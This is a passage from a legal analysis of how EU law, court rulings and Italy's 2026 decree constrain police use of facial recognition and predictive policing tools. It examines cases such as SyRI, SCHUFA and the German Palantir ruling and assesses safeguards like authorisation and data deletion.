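| Confirmation by two people | Two trained people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it | Starts on 2 December 2027, and the law can exempt police |
| Complaints | Anyone can complain to the market surveillance authority | No right to a reasoned decision |
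| Fines | Up to €35 million, or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover if higher, for breaking a ban | Each state decides how far public authorities can be fined |

A market surveillance authority checks that products comply with EU rules. For police systems, the Act requires it to be a data protection authority or a body with equivalent independence. The two authorities notified of a scan may therefore be the same office, which would make the double notice a weaker safeguard than it appears.

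Article 5(4), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), keeps sensitive operational data out of the notices, with good reason while the police are still looking for a fugitive. But without the watchlist or the intelligence behind the choice of station, no one can check whether the scan was strictly necessary. The authority therefore has to respond to a notice by using its powers under the Law Enforcement Directive to ask for the file. National law should require it to do so for at least a sample of scans, since under *Kanev* it also matters whether supervision works in practice.

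The annual reports are the only part of this system meant for the public. *Recital 36* describes the national reports, and Article 5(7) requires the European Commission to publish its own, though it does not appear to have done so yet. The Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) is a separate review of whether the list of bans needs changing. It notes that the rules for enforcing the bans would apply only from 2 August 2026 and that states were still designating the responsible authorities in May 2026. Member states told the Commission that they had little practical experience with the bans. Even a complete annual report would contain only totals. It could show that a country's judges had never refused a request, but not whether officers had exceeded a particular approval.

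The two-person check guards against misidentification. In a case described by epicenter.works, software wrongly identified an Austrian man as the leader of a criminal organisation, which led to an international arrest warrant and two months in prison. But the check is weakest in policing, where a mistake does the most harm, because EU or national law can exempt the police if it considers the requirement disproportionate. Until December 2027, the main protection is the rule in Article 5(3) against relying solely on the system's output. One officer glancing at two pictures might satisfy that rule. A national law should therefore keep the two-person check and require each person to decide before seeing the other's answer.

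The fines are also of limited use against the police. The ban on live biometric identification covers only its use for law enforcement, so those who break it will nearly always be public authorities. A state that exempts its authorities from fines removes the Act's best-known penalty from the ban that concerns them most. People can still claim compensation for unlawful processing under Article 56 of the Directive, but they can expect little from Strasbourg. In both *Kanev* and *Szelényi*, the court decided that finding a violation was sufficient redress for the applicants' harm.

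## Can predictive policing meet the same standards?

Predictive policing uses data analysis to estimate who may commit a crime, or where and when crime may happen. Unlike live biometric identification, which looks for someone the police want to find, it often starts without a specific person to look for. Its results are also harder to check. An officer can resolve a doubtful face match by looking at a passport, but no document shows whether a man will commit a robbery next month. If the police visit him first, they may never learn whether the prediction was right.

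Suppose a town has had a series of burglaries. The police could use a person-based tool to score residents by how likely they are to break into a house, or a place-based tool to mark the streets where the next burglary is most likely. They could also use a data analysis platform to search linked police databases for people connected with several of the burgled houses, such as a man who reported a stolen bicycle near one and witnessed an accident near another. The AI Act bans some person-based tools and does little to restrict the rest, so most of the limits come from the courts.

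### What Article 5(1)(d) bans

The scope of the ban on predicting crime "solely" from a person's profile or traits depends on what counts as profiling. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for instance their reliability, behaviour or movements. The recital on the ban gives nationality, place of birth, number of children, debts and type of car as examples of the characteristics covered. In the European Commission's clearest example of a banned system, the police use age, nationality, address, car and marital status to predict who will commit terrorist offences.

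The word "solely" leaves room for evasion, because a developer could add one more input and argue that the score no longer depends only on a profile. The Commission therefore expects any other element to be real, substantial and meaningful. This reading is sensible, but the Guidelines provide no way to measure how much is enough. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the provision is limited in scope and leaves much crime prediction lawful.

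The Commission gives the example of a police tool that scores children on their risk of future violence and property crime, partly from the risk scores of their siblings, friends and parents. Officers then register the children, check on them more often and refer them to youth services. The Commission considers this tool likely to be banned. Police information about an older brother, however extensive, does not link a younger child to a crime.

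In another example, officers suspect two men of planning an armed robbery because the men used dark-web chat groups to discuss buying weapons. The police may combine number-plate records of the men's cars with predictions about places, because the suspicion already existed and rests on verifiable facts.

Two of the examples that the Commission places outside the ban are more doubtful. In one, an AI system flags crowd behaviour that suggests someone is about to commit a crime, and a person then reviews the result. But Article 5(1)(d) exempts support for a human assessment that is "already" based on verifiable facts, and here the suspicion starts with the system.

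In the other example, a judge deciding whether to detain a defendant before trial uses a risk tool trained on data such as age group, income and employment. Evidence that the defendant committed a robbery does not show that he will commit another, and a forecast that relies on his income comes close to what the ban is meant to prevent. If the Commission is right about this example, the ban mainly protects people whom the police do not yet suspect of anything.

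The ban in Article 5 does not cover predictions about places, but the Commission treats a system as person-based if the police add a neighbourhood's risk score to the profile of someone who lives there. Person-based systems that the ban does not cover are high-risk, while place-based tools are not on the high-risk list. The ban also applies only to AI systems, and a simple points formula written entirely by people may not count as one.

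The Law Enforcement Directive applies whether or not a tool counts as AI. Article 11 prohibits the police from making decisions solely by automated means when those decisions seriously affect someone, unless a law allows it and gives the person at least a right to human intervention. It also prohibits profiling that discriminates on the basis of sensitive data, such as ethnic origin.

### The passenger data ruling

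The case in which the CJEU most closely examined a system for predicting crime concerned air travel. Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send the booking records of every passenger on flights between the EU and other countries to a national passenger information unit. The records include names, contact details, payment information and itineraries. Before each flight arrives or departs, software compares the records with databases and with criteria that suggest involvement in terrorism or serious crime. Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights association that later brought the security clearance case, challenged the Belgian law that implemented the directive.

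In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19, 2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union called the surveillance of air passengers under the Passenger Name Record Directive "continuous, untargeted and systematic" and found that it seriously interferes with the rights to private life and data protection. Taken together, booking records can reveal someone's travel habits, relationships, finances and state of health. The court upheld the directive by reading strict limits into it.

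The first limits concern what the software may look for. The units may compare passengers only with databases of people or objects that the authorities are seeking or have under alert. The criteria must target people whom officers could reasonably suspect, and must include circumstances that point to innocence as well as guilt. They may not put people at a disadvantage because of characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion or political opinion, even through neutral wording. The authorities must review the criteria regularly to reduce false matches.

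The directive also says that the criteria must be "pre-determined". The judges concluded that this excludes self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or the weight of each one, without human intervention or review. They also objected more broadly that AI can be opaque, so it might be impossible to say why a program had flagged a particular passenger. In that case, an official could not check the match properly, and the passenger could not challenge it effectively in court.

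A person must check every match because many are wrong. According to figures the judges had, reviewers in 2018 and 2019 rejected at least five of every six people the software had identified. The unit may pass a name to the police only if the reviewer finds grounds for reasonable suspicion and no sign of discrimination. Member states must give reviewers clear, objective criteria, and the unit must document each step.

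Authorities do not have to show passengers the criteria while they are still handling the case, but passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and the software work, so that they can decide whether to sue. If a passenger sues, the court must be able to examine the criteria and all the evidence, and so must the passenger unless state security is at risk.

The court also limited how many people the system covers. A state may screen all flights within the EU only while it faces a genuine terrorist threat. Otherwise it may screen only the routes, travel patterns or airports where indications justify it. After six months, it may keep only the records of passengers whom objective evidence links to a risk.

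This ruling gives only weak support for live face scanning at a city railway station. A government could cite it because the judges let states screen every passenger on external flights to fight serious crime, although they had refused to allow general storage of phone records for the same purpose. But the permission concerns people entering or leaving the EU and crimes linked to air travel, and for flights within the EU the court's conditions resemble those for phone records.

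### Is a human check enough?

Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar (2025) argue in *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* that the court missed the main problem. The people sought are so rare among passengers that most alerts will be wrong, as with face scans. At an accuracy of 99.9%, they expect about 500,000 false matches a year in the EU. Removing bias from the software would not change this. They also call the court's reliance on human reviewers a legal fiction. EDRi, in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022), also regrets that the judges upheld the system.

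The criticism is partly fair. The judges did consider false matches, and said the system's suitability depended essentially on the later check. But a reviewer can only reject a match by looking more closely at the passenger's data, which is a further intrusion on someone who has done nothing. A reviewer can also accept a match that is wrong, and the court did not require the authorities to count how many accepted matches uncovered a crime.

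The public may object to false matches less than critics do. Wernick and colleagues surveyed 1,550 adults in Finland and estimated that respondents would accept false matches for 14.7% of air passengers. The researchers suggest that Finns have unusually high trust in their authorities and that people find it hard to weigh harm to strangers. But public opinion does not determine whether a measure is strictly necessary, because the passengers whom officers pull aside have rights even if most travellers accept the risk on their behalf.

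### The German ruling on police databases

In 2017 the German state of Hesse bought Gotham, an analysis program from the American company Palantir, and ran it under the name hessenDATA. The government argued that investigators had missed important connections because their data was scattered across databases, notably in the murders committed by the neo-Nazi group NSU. By late 2022, 2,099 people had access to the platform, and police used it in about 14,000 cases a year. In some 12,000 of those cases, police aimed to prevent future crimes before any danger had arisen.

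The platform automatically imported the police's case management files, which hold data on victims, witnesses, people involved in road accidents and anyone who has made a complaint. The interior ministry told the court that nobody in those files was "uninvolved" in the police sense. In some investigations, officers could also add records of every phone that had used a particular mast, and a single such query produced around 100,000 pieces of data.

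In *Automated data analysis* (2023), the Federal Constitutional Court held that when police analyse data automatically, they interfere with the rights of everyone whose data they process, in addition to the interference caused by collecting it. Linking files can produce new knowledge about a person and even come close to a full profile. The technique can be lawful, but the conditions for using it vary with how intrusive it is, which depends mainly on the data and methods that the law permits.

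| How intrusive the analysis is | What it may protect | What danger the police need |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, for example profiles of people drawn from almost unlimited data | Particularly weighty interests, such as life, liberty or the security of the state | At least an "identifiable" danger |
| Less serious, because the law narrows the data and methods | Interests of at least considerable weight, or particularly weighty ones | An identifiable danger in the first case, a lower threshold in the second |
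| Slight, because the police learn only what they could have found by hand, or only about places | Purposes compatible with those for which the police collected the data | Some specific grounds, but no further threshold |

An identifiable danger requires specific facts that indicate what kind of incident may happen within a foreseeable time and that particular people are likely to be involved. A general belief that burglars tend to strike again is not enough.

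The court considered it particularly intrusive to predict how dangerous an individual is, and generally less intrusive to search for dangerous places. It also saw a drawback in methods that search for statistical patterns without starting from known facts, because people may then come under suspicion for a pattern the software found rather than for anything they did.

If a parliament wants the police to analyse data before any identifiable danger exists, it must itself limit the data and methods they use. The statute must name the databases that officers may connect, or provide for published rules that name them. It must also expressly exclude self-learning systems and restrict automation. Officials may settle technical details if they publish them in general terms. When an identifiable danger does exist, the court did not rule out self-learning systems, but it required special safeguards.

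The Hesse and Hamburg laws failed because they let police use nearly any data and any method at a low threshold. Both governments replied that the police did much less in practice, but the judges looked at what the law allowed, since police powers can expand as technology develops. This is a stricter approach to foreseeability than the English courts took in *Bridges*. Hamburg's provision, which its police had never used, became void immediately. Hesse could keep using its provision until the end of September 2023 under tight interim conditions, including a written justification for each case.

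### What German legislators have done since

Hesse passed a new law in 2023. GFF, the civil rights organisation that brought the original complaints, says in *Information and resources on automated data analysis* that the state still leaves essential rules to the police. GFF filed a new complaint in June 2024 and another against Bavaria's law in July 2025. It says Bavarian police used their own Gotham-based platform for at least a year without a legal basis. The Federal Constitutional Court has not decided either complaint. North Rhine-Westphalia rewrote its law extensively in late 2025, and in February 2026 the court declined to hear GFF's complaint against that state, which does not amount to approving the new law.

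The federal government now wants similar powers for the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police. Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, objects that the drafts do nothing to stop officers from searching all the data, and leave questions about discrimination, human control and legal remedies unanswered. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find it hard to understand why legislators make so little use of the court's detailed advice, especially on which databases to include.

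One likely explanation is that following the advice would make the platforms less useful. Investigators value them because they search everything, and any database that a parliament excludes may be the one with the missing link. Pfeffer (2026) notes in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* that these tools are already regularly high-risk systems under the AI Act and that their constitutional limits often remain unsettled. The ruling is therefore clearer about what makes a statute unlawful than about how much a lawful one may permit.

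### SyRI and the secret risk model

The first major judgment on a secret risk model came from the Netherlands and concerned a system called SyRI. Dutch law let public bodies use SyRI to pool data on matters such as work, taxes, fines, housing, debts and benefits. The system applied a risk model to the data and reported people who seemed worth investigating for benefit, tax or labour law fraud. The government refused to disclose the model or its indicators, arguing that fraudsters could adapt to them. The authorities did not tell people that the system had reported them.

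In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law breached Article 8 of the Convention. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate and important aim and that a risk report was not itself a penalty. But it found that a report could still significantly affect someone's private life. Because neither the court nor the people affected could check how the model worked, the court could not tell whether the interference was proportionate. The court also saw a risk of discrimination, because the authorities had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The government did not appeal.

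The SyRI judgment concerned welfare fraud, where secrecy is less necessary than in a search for terrorists, and it does not bind courts in other cases. Its reasoning is still useful for police tools because the judges did not require the state to publish everything. They left open whether other safeguards could have compensated for the secrecy, but SyRI lacked sufficient ones. The passenger data ruling suggests what such safeguards might be, since it allows the criteria to stay confidential at first but lets a court inspect them.

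### When a score decides in practice

Police forces often answer criticism of risk scores by saying that an officer makes the final decision. The CJEU considered a similar argument in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (C-634/21, 2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will repay a debt. After a bank refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA for the data behind her score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrets, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

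The judges held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision under the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency would owe people no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not explain a calculation it did not know.

Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive restricts automated decisions in similar terms, so the same reasoning should apply to the police. If officers nearly always do what a score suggests, the score is in effect the decision. A law must then authorise it and provide safeguards. No CJEU judgment has yet applied *SCHUFA* to a police risk score.

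### A person-based tool in Spain

Spanish police have used a system called VioGén since 2007 to assess the risk that a violent partner will attack again. After a woman reports violence, officers answer a standard set of questions, and the software rates her risk. The rating helps determine what protection she gets. Officers can overrule it, but The New York Times reported in 2024 that they accepted it about 95% of the time. The newspaper also reported that in a judicial review of 98 killings, 55 of the women had been rated at negligible or low risk.

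Those figures show that officers' formal power to overrule a score may rarely change the outcome. Under the reasoning in *SCHUFA*, a rating that officers accept 19 times out of 20 should count as an automated decision. The figures leave out women whom the ratings helped to protect, so they do not show that officers would judge better without the ratings.

The tool probably falls outside Article 5(1)(d), since a report of violence gives officers facts linked to a crime. Its necessity is also easy to defend. In *Kurt v. Austria* (2021), the ECtHR required authorities to assess the risk in domestic violence cases thoroughly and on their own initiative, and regarded standardised checklists as a useful aid.

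Foreseeability and review need more work. The law should state what information officers collect about the man and the woman, what each rating leads to and when an officer must depart from it. A woman with a low rating needs a quick way to contest it before she is hurt. If a high rating leads to restrictions on the man, he must be able to learn the reasons. The police should also check whether the ratings matched later violence, for women with low ratings as well as high ones.

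### Linking crimes to find a suspect

Italian police use a different approach in Delia, a system first deployed in Milan in 2008 under the name KeyCrime. According to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Italy* (2026), Delia compares robberies by features such as the weapon, the type of shop, the escape route and the robber's appearance. It then links offences that the same person probably committed and estimates where, when and how the robber will strike next.

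The economist Giovanni Mastrobuoni studied the system in Milan, where two police forces rotated between parts of the city and only one had the software. That force solved more robberies. This is better evidence than most police claims because, with the rotation, neither force could simply pick the easier cases. The study did not measure how often the software linked a robbery to the wrong man.

Delia is easier to justify than a score for every resident because it starts from crimes that have happened, so officers can explain why a robbery is in the analysis. But witnesses' descriptions include ethnicity and accent. Using these details to describe one robber is ordinary detective work. If the forecast then sends officers to a street to look for anyone of that ethnicity, the description has become a profile of a group. The police would have to show that using sensitive data such as ethnicity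 is strictly necessary.

Italy's interior ministry has built a system called Giove on the same principles. According to the Blavatnik School of Government, police had still not submitted the required impact assessment to the data protection authority by June 2026. The authority needs the assessment to check what data Giove uses and which safeguards apply, so good results in Milan would not excuse the failure to submit it.

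### A place-based tool in Italy

X-Law, which police first tested in Naples and later adopted in cities including Venice and Parma, maps where thefts or robberies are likely. The system updates the maps every 30 minutes and forecasts up to about two hours ahead. It combines past complaints and police reports with demographic and socio-economic data about each area.

There is little independent evidence on how accurate such tools are, and the results depend on what the tools are compared with. In trials in Los Angeles and the English county of Kent, software predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as police analysts did. The company that sold the software was later called Geolitica, and some of its founders helped run the trials.

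The Markup, an American news site, checked 23,631 of Geolitica's 2018 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type, a success rate below 0.5%. Deterrence from extra patrols cannot explain this, because Plainfield's police said they hardly used the software. A low rate is partly unavoidable when each prediction covers a small block for a few hours, but officers who follow the predictions will still find nothing almost every time.

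Place-based tools can also be biased without processing any data about race. The statisticians Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied Geolitica's published method to drug crime records from Oakland, California. The software would have sent police to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although surveys suggested that both groups used drugs at similar rates. The records showed where the police had looked for drugs in the past. If officers follow the software's predictions and make more arrests in those places, the new arrests seem to confirm the predictions. The problem should be smaller for burglaries, which victims usually report.

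A statute for a tool like X-Law could be fairly short. It would need to specify the offences and data covered, exclude names and other personal details from the output, and prohibit officers from adding an area's score to anyone's file. Necessity is easier to show when the tool only changes a patrol car's route, which is why the German judges were relatively relaxed about predictions for places. The law should still require the police to compare the tool with a simple map of past crimes. If the software predicts crime no better than the map, the police have no justification for giving it socio-economic data about the residents.

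It is harder to decide what officers may do once they reach an area that a system has flagged. In *Gillan and Quinton v. the United Kingdom* (2010), police had searched two people near an arms fair in London under a power that required no suspicion, only an authorisation for the area. The authorisations covered all of Greater London, and officials had renewed them continuously for years. The ECtHR found the power too broad to count as lawful. A forecast of crime in an area is no better a reason to search the people there than those authorisations were.

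### Can an opaque model be foreseeable?

Critics argue that an opaque model can never satisfy the foreseeability requirement. If even the police cannot say which combination of facts makes someone suspicious, the public cannot learn it from a statute. The SyRI judgment and the CJEU's concern about unexplainable AI both support this argument.

Defenders of predictive policing reply that foreseeability has never required a state to publish how it chooses its targets. In *Zakharov*, the ECtHR accepted that the law need not warn a suspect about a wiretap. Defenders argue that the law should instead limit which data are used and how the result is used, and specify who checks it. They add that detectives also act on hunches that outsiders can't examine, and are not required to publish their reasoning.

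The comparison with a hunch helps the critics more. Before searching a home, a detective with a hunch must usually find facts that a judge can examine. If officers treat a model's output the same way, as a reason to look for facts, the model's opacity does limited harm. But if the output itself justifies the search, nobody can examine the reason for the search, and rules on the model's inputs will not solve that.

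Why a model is opaque also matters. If officials refuse to disclose it, as with SyRI, a court can remedy that by inspecting it. If it is too complex for anyone to follow but was fixed before use, experts can at least rerun it on the same data, change one fact at a time and measure its errors. The CJEU's objection to systems that alter their own criteria does not directly apply to a fixed model, but its objection to unexplained matches still does. Wernick and colleagues cite research suggesting that even a self-learning system might comply if people can explain it and intervene.

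A model that keeps changing is the hardest to defend, because the version that flagged someone may no longer exist by the time they sue. The AI Act does not prohibit such systems, and the CJEU excluded them partly because of the word "pre-determined" in the passenger data directive. But the judges were also concerned about the right to an effective remedy, which comes from Article 47 of the Charter and applies to any police tool within EU law. A police force using such a model would at least have to freeze and store each version, and have a person approve every change.

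Explanations given after a decision can help. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), another case about credit scoring, the CJEU held that a person is entitled to an intelligible account of how the system used their data, and that a complex formula alone is not enough. A company that invokes trade secrets must show them to the authority or court, which decides what the person may see. The Law Enforcement Directive gives people no express right to learn the logic behind an automated decision, so national police law would have to add one.

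Rules on inputs, use and review can therefore be enough for a map that guides patrols, or for a list of leads that officers must confirm independently, but not when a person's score is the main reason for searching their home or placing them under surveillance. If the only reason the police can give a judge for choosing a man is that the software scored him 87 out of 100, the judge has no facts to weigh and should refuse the request.

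## Do the first national laws meet the standards?

Italy has written a detailed law to use the AI Act's exceptions. On 4 August 2026, its ministers approved a decree on police use of AI, and McConvey reported on 1 October that the country had switched on live facial recognition. Hungary, by contrast, allowed facial recognition for minor offences in 2025, including attending a banned march.

Italian police had tried facial recognition before without a proper law. In April 2021 Italy's data protection authority ruled against SARI Real Time, a system the interior ministry had bought for migration and public order work. The civil liberties group Statewatch said the system had no legal basis and amounted to planned mass surveillance. In 2025 the authority also stopped the use of facial recognition at Rome's Olympic Stadium, and the investigative outlet IrpiMedia's *Privacy watchdog halted facial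 recognition at Rome's Olympic Stadium* warned that a new law could bring it back.

The new law began with Law 132 of September 2025, in which parliament delegated the task of regulating police AI to the government. Ministers approved a first draft on 10 June 2026, sent it to parliament two weeks later, and changed parts of it before the final vote in August. Publication took longer than expected, partly because of a dispute over data the police may keep, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition*. The wording in the Gazzetta Ufficiale, Italy's official journal, may therefore differ on that point from the text ministers approved.

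### Three powers with different approvers

The decree regulates three uses of facial recognition. Two are live, and the other is a search of recorded footage.

| | Preventive live scan (Article 8) | Live scan in a criminal investigation (new Article 359-ter of the code of criminal procedure) | Search of recorded footage (Article 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Prevent a terrorist attack or a threat to life or safety, or find missing people and certain victims | Find a suspect or a convicted person | Identify a suspect after a crime |
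| Who approves | Public prosecutor | Judge for preliminary investigations | Public prosecutor |
| When the police need approval | Before the scan, or afterwards if it is urgent | Before the scan, or afterwards if it is urgent | Police must ask within 24 hours of activating the system |

Several Italian newspapers described the result as a double check. Il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026) and Vinciguerra's *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto* (2026) list control by both prosecutor and judge among the new guarantees. This is misleading for preventive scans, which no judge approves. According to Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026), the deputy justice minister, Francesco Paolo Sisto, was more careful, telling reporters that prosecutors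 and judges would share the supervision in different ways, but he did not explain how.

### How a preventive scan works

Under *Atto del Governo n. 418* (2026), the government's June draft with its explanatory report, a senior officer must request authorisation from the public prosecutor in the main city of the judicial district. The officer may be, for example, a provincial police chief, a provincial commander of the Carabinieri or the finance police, or the head of certain central services. If the prosecutor agrees, the written authorisation must state the purpose and duration, define the area and name the people sought.

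An authorisation lasts for up to 15 days. The draft let the prosecutor extend it repeatedly, 15 days at a time, with no overall maximum. Il Sole 24 Ore describes the approved text as allowing an extension of "a further fifteen days", which could mean one extension or several. Even one 15-day scan at a station with 50,000 passengers a day checks up to 750,000 faces, and repeated extensions could keep the cameras running for months.

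The police may compare faces only with a database created for that particular purpose. They can fill it with images from existing police archives or images they obtained lawfully in their work, but not with pictures scraped indiscriminately from the internet. Sisto said that the police must delete the database when the authorisation expires. This is one of the better parts of the decree, because it prevents a watchlist built to find one missing child from becoming a permanent list of everyone the police have looked for.

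In an emergency, meaning a risk of serious and irreparable harm, the police may start at once and tell the prosecutor by phone. They must file the request within 24 hours of switching the system on, and the prosecutor has another 24 hours to decide. The second deadline improves on the AI Act, which sets no time limit for the decision. A scan that the prosecutor later finds unjustified could still run for two days.

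### How a scan in an investigation works

When the police want to find a suspect in an ongoing investigation, the decision rests with the judge for preliminary investigations, who does not lead the inquiry. This route is separate from the preventive one, according to *Italian AI Act decrees* (2026), by the company noze.

In urgent cases the AI Act's own limit applies to this route, so authorisation must be requested within 24 hours of the start of use. The 48 hours that Italian law allows for phone records would be too long.

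*Osservazioni e raccomandazioni in materia di utilizzo di intelligenza artificiale* (2026), a submission published by Italy's lower house of parliament, recommends that legislators exclude drug trafficking from live scanning altogether. The AI Act allows Italy to include it, but there is a good case for leaving it out. Drug investigations are common and suspects range from importers to street dealers, so this is the offence most likely to make an exceptional power routine.

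### The dispute over Article 10

Most of the argument in Italy was about Article 10, which covered cameras with "retrospective" facial recognition in places or at events where the police expect public order problems. As drafted, it would have let the police process the faces of everyone who came in and keep the biometric data for seven days, in case somebody committed a crime. Padella (2026), in *AI Act all'italiana*, described this as creating facial databases of everyone at a public event. Federica Paolucci, a constitutional law researcher at Bocconi University in Milan, devoted her testimony to the article (*Osservazioni sullo schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale*, 2026). The submission on drug trafficking asked parliament to delete the article.

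The police would have identified people only after a crime, but the label "retrospective" obscured that they would have turned every spectator's face into biometric data at the entrance. A fan at a football match would have been in the database even if no crime occurred.

In Opinion 531 of 14 July, the data protection authority approved the draft decree subject to conditions. It objected that processing everyone's face automatically and indiscriminately did not fit Article 26(10) of the AI Act, which allows targeted searches for people suspected or convicted of a crime.

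On 31 July the European Commission warned Italy that using AI to monitor citizens "breaks the rules". Eunews' *EU warns Italy over facial recognition* (2026) quoted the warning and restated the three circumstances in which the Act permits live recognition. Italy's governing coalition was also divided. Forza Italia, one of its parties, had a committee vote postponed, and its rapporteur Cristina Rossello asked for clear rules and robust safeguards, Il Sole 24 Ore reported. The interior minister, Matteo Piantedosi, insisted that there would be no "Grande Fratello", or Big Brother. Sisto, also of Forza Italia, said that nothing automatic was left to artificial intelligence.

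Four days later the government changed the article. Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026) links the changes to the warning from Brussels. According to the reports that noze summarises, the cameras now record ordinary images without processing anyone's face in advance. The police may start facial recognition only after a confirmed offence, and must delete the images after seven days unless an investigation is open. They may search only for people already under suspicion. The reference database must meet minimum requirements and may not grow as officers collect more material.

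The government could have defended the original version by citing the CJEU, which lets states order the storage of phone records for everyone in a busy or high-crime place, and a stadium is such a place. But the Law Enforcement Directive allows the processing of facial data only when it is strictly necessary. Investigators could get nearly the same result by recording ordinary video and analysing it after a crime. The government has now adopted that approach, which makes it very hard to argue that the original version was strictly necessary.

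### Is the decree precise enough?

Italy's decree meets the standards on most points. It limits the purposes, specifies which officers may request authorisation and which prosecutor decides, restricts the sources of reference images and sets a maximum duration. The Russian law in *Zakharov* and the policies in *Bridges* gave the police far more discretion. The decree also adds much to Article 5, so Italy avoids the main danger of copying the Act into national law.

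The draft decree is weakest in how it defines the people sought. It allows the police to look for and follow people who are "specifically identified or identifiable" in connection with a threat or a search. It would be reasonable for "identifiable" to cover a man whom a witness saw leaving a bomb in a bin, if the police have an image of his face but not his name. But the word could also cover an entire political group from which the police expect an attack. The AI Act's term, "specifically targeted individual", is narrower. An Italian prosecutor should read the decree in that narrower sense, because the Act prevails over national law.

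The explanatory report's account of Article 8 also mentions neither a match threshold nor a deadline for deleting the faces of passers-by who do not match. After *Bridges*, the missing deadline is the more serious omission. Other rules could supply one, but if they do not, passers-by in Italy have to rely on the software to delete their faces.

Another provision in the draft could cause trouble because it states that the decree creates no obligations beyond those in the AI Act. It may be meant to reassure police forces and suppliers, but Article 5 deliberately leaves the detailed rules on live scanning to national law. A court should not let the police use this provision to avoid a condition in the decree.

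### Does it make the police prove necessity?

Article 8 of Italy's draft decree requires a reasoned request and limits the authorisation to a specific event or the strictly necessary period. The draft's list of what an authorisation must contain does not include an explanation of why milder methods would fail. The AI Act still requires whoever approves a scan to be satisfied that it is necessary and proportionate, and that rule applies directly in Italy. But prosecutors will probably work from the decree's list, so an authorisation that names a purpose, an area, a person and a date could look complete even if nobody had asked whether officers with a photograph would have done just as well.

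The decree is clearer about who is on the list than about why the police expect to find them in a particular place. If police in Turin are looking for a missing teenager, the decree requires them to name her and draw an area on a map. They could easily justify scanning Genoa's main station if she has friends in that city, but the text does not obviously prevent a prosecutor from approving a scan of every large station between Turin and Genoa. The prosecutor should still require a link between the place and the aim, because the CJEU's rulings on phone records require one.

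Article 3 of the draft also requires a qualified person to review the results of any AI system the police use, not just facial recognition, before those results can affect anyone's legal position. This useful rule protects people from wrong matches but does not reduce the number of people the cameras scan.

### A prosecutor or a judge?

The most controversial part of Article 8 was who should approve preventive scans. Some members of the majority wanted a judge. Cimmarusti reports in *Real-time facial recognition* that the lower house's committee on EU policy proposed having the police apply to a "magistrate", which in Italy can mean a judge or a prosecutor, but that ministers kept the prosecutor.

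The Italian government has a respectable argument that a prosecutor's approval is enough. Article 5(3) of the AI Act allows a judicial authority to give authorisation, and Italian prosecutors belong to the judiciary and do not take orders from ministers. Under Italian law, the same senior police officers already ask the same prosecutors to approve preventive wiretaps. *Prokuratuur* concerned a prosecutor who was leading an investigation, and even Gialuz, who recommended giving the task to a judge, accepted that the ruling does not directly cover prevention.

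The argument works best for threats, such as a planned bombing that nobody has yet attempted, but it works badly for victims of crimes such as kidnapping, because the crime has already happened and a prosecutor is normally investigating it. In Italy the district prosecutors who approve scans under Article 8 also lead investigations into kidnapping for ransom, human trafficking and terrorism. So the office investigating a kidnapping may also decide whether the police can scan a city's stations for the victim. The same office may even be investigating a planned attack already, because preparing one is often a crime in itself.

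A prosecutor in that position would probably not count as the neutral third party that the CJEU requires. She may in good faith want to find the victim quickly, but she has no reason to think hard about the other people in the station. The simple solution would be to send every request to the judge who already decides on scans for suspects. Judges handle urgent wiretap requests, so the government cannot easily claim they would be too slow, and the emergency procedure would remain available.

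The same problem is clearer in Article 10. The police search recorded footage because a crime has been committed, so a prosecutor is in charge of the case. The police also do not have to wait for authorisation before they start, even when nothing is urgent. They have 24 hours from activation to request it, half of what Article 26(10) will allow. Tracing one person this way through a week of footage from a stadium and the streets around it falls short of *Landeck*. Italy already sends ordinary requests for phone records to a judge, and it is hard to see why a record of someone's movements should get less protection when it comes from cameras.

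### Data the police may keep without approval

If the police break the rules of Article 8 or the prosecutor refuses approval, the police must stop at once, delete everything the system captured or produced, and not use the results. The approved text adds an exception for data "lawfully obtained on another legal basis". It does not identify that basis beyond referring to Legislative Decree 51 of 2018, the Italian law that implements the Law Enforcement Directive.

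The exception has an innocent meaning, since the Commission's Guidelines also let the police keep an old custody photograph after a refusal.

It could also mean much more. Stations have ordinary security cameras, and the police may have a separate right to obtain their footage. If a live scan was refused, officers could delete the matches and keep the video, arguing that they were entitled to it anyway. If somebody then committed a crime there, the police could get approval under Article 10 to search the same faces in the recording.

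Before the decree was final, the data protection authority warned of a "substantial weakening of the safeguards" and made it a condition that the law define when the police may keep data. The text of 4 August does not meet that condition, because ministers did not list the cases. The authority's chairman, Pasquale Stanzione, later repeated that facial recognition must not become a tool of indiscriminate surveillance. The undefined exception is the easiest defect in Article 8 to repair, since one sentence limiting it to data that the police held before the scan would be enough.

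According to Cimmarusti, Article 10 requires the police to delete the results if they miss the deadline or the prosecutor refuses, "unless they constitute evidence of a criminal offence". Police run these searches to find such evidence, so the more an unauthorised search finds, the more they may keep. From 2 December 2027, Article 26(10) of the AI Act will require them to delete the personal data linked to a search after a refusal, with no exception for useful results. Unless Italy changes its exception by then, its courts will have to set it aside.

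### Who checks afterwards?

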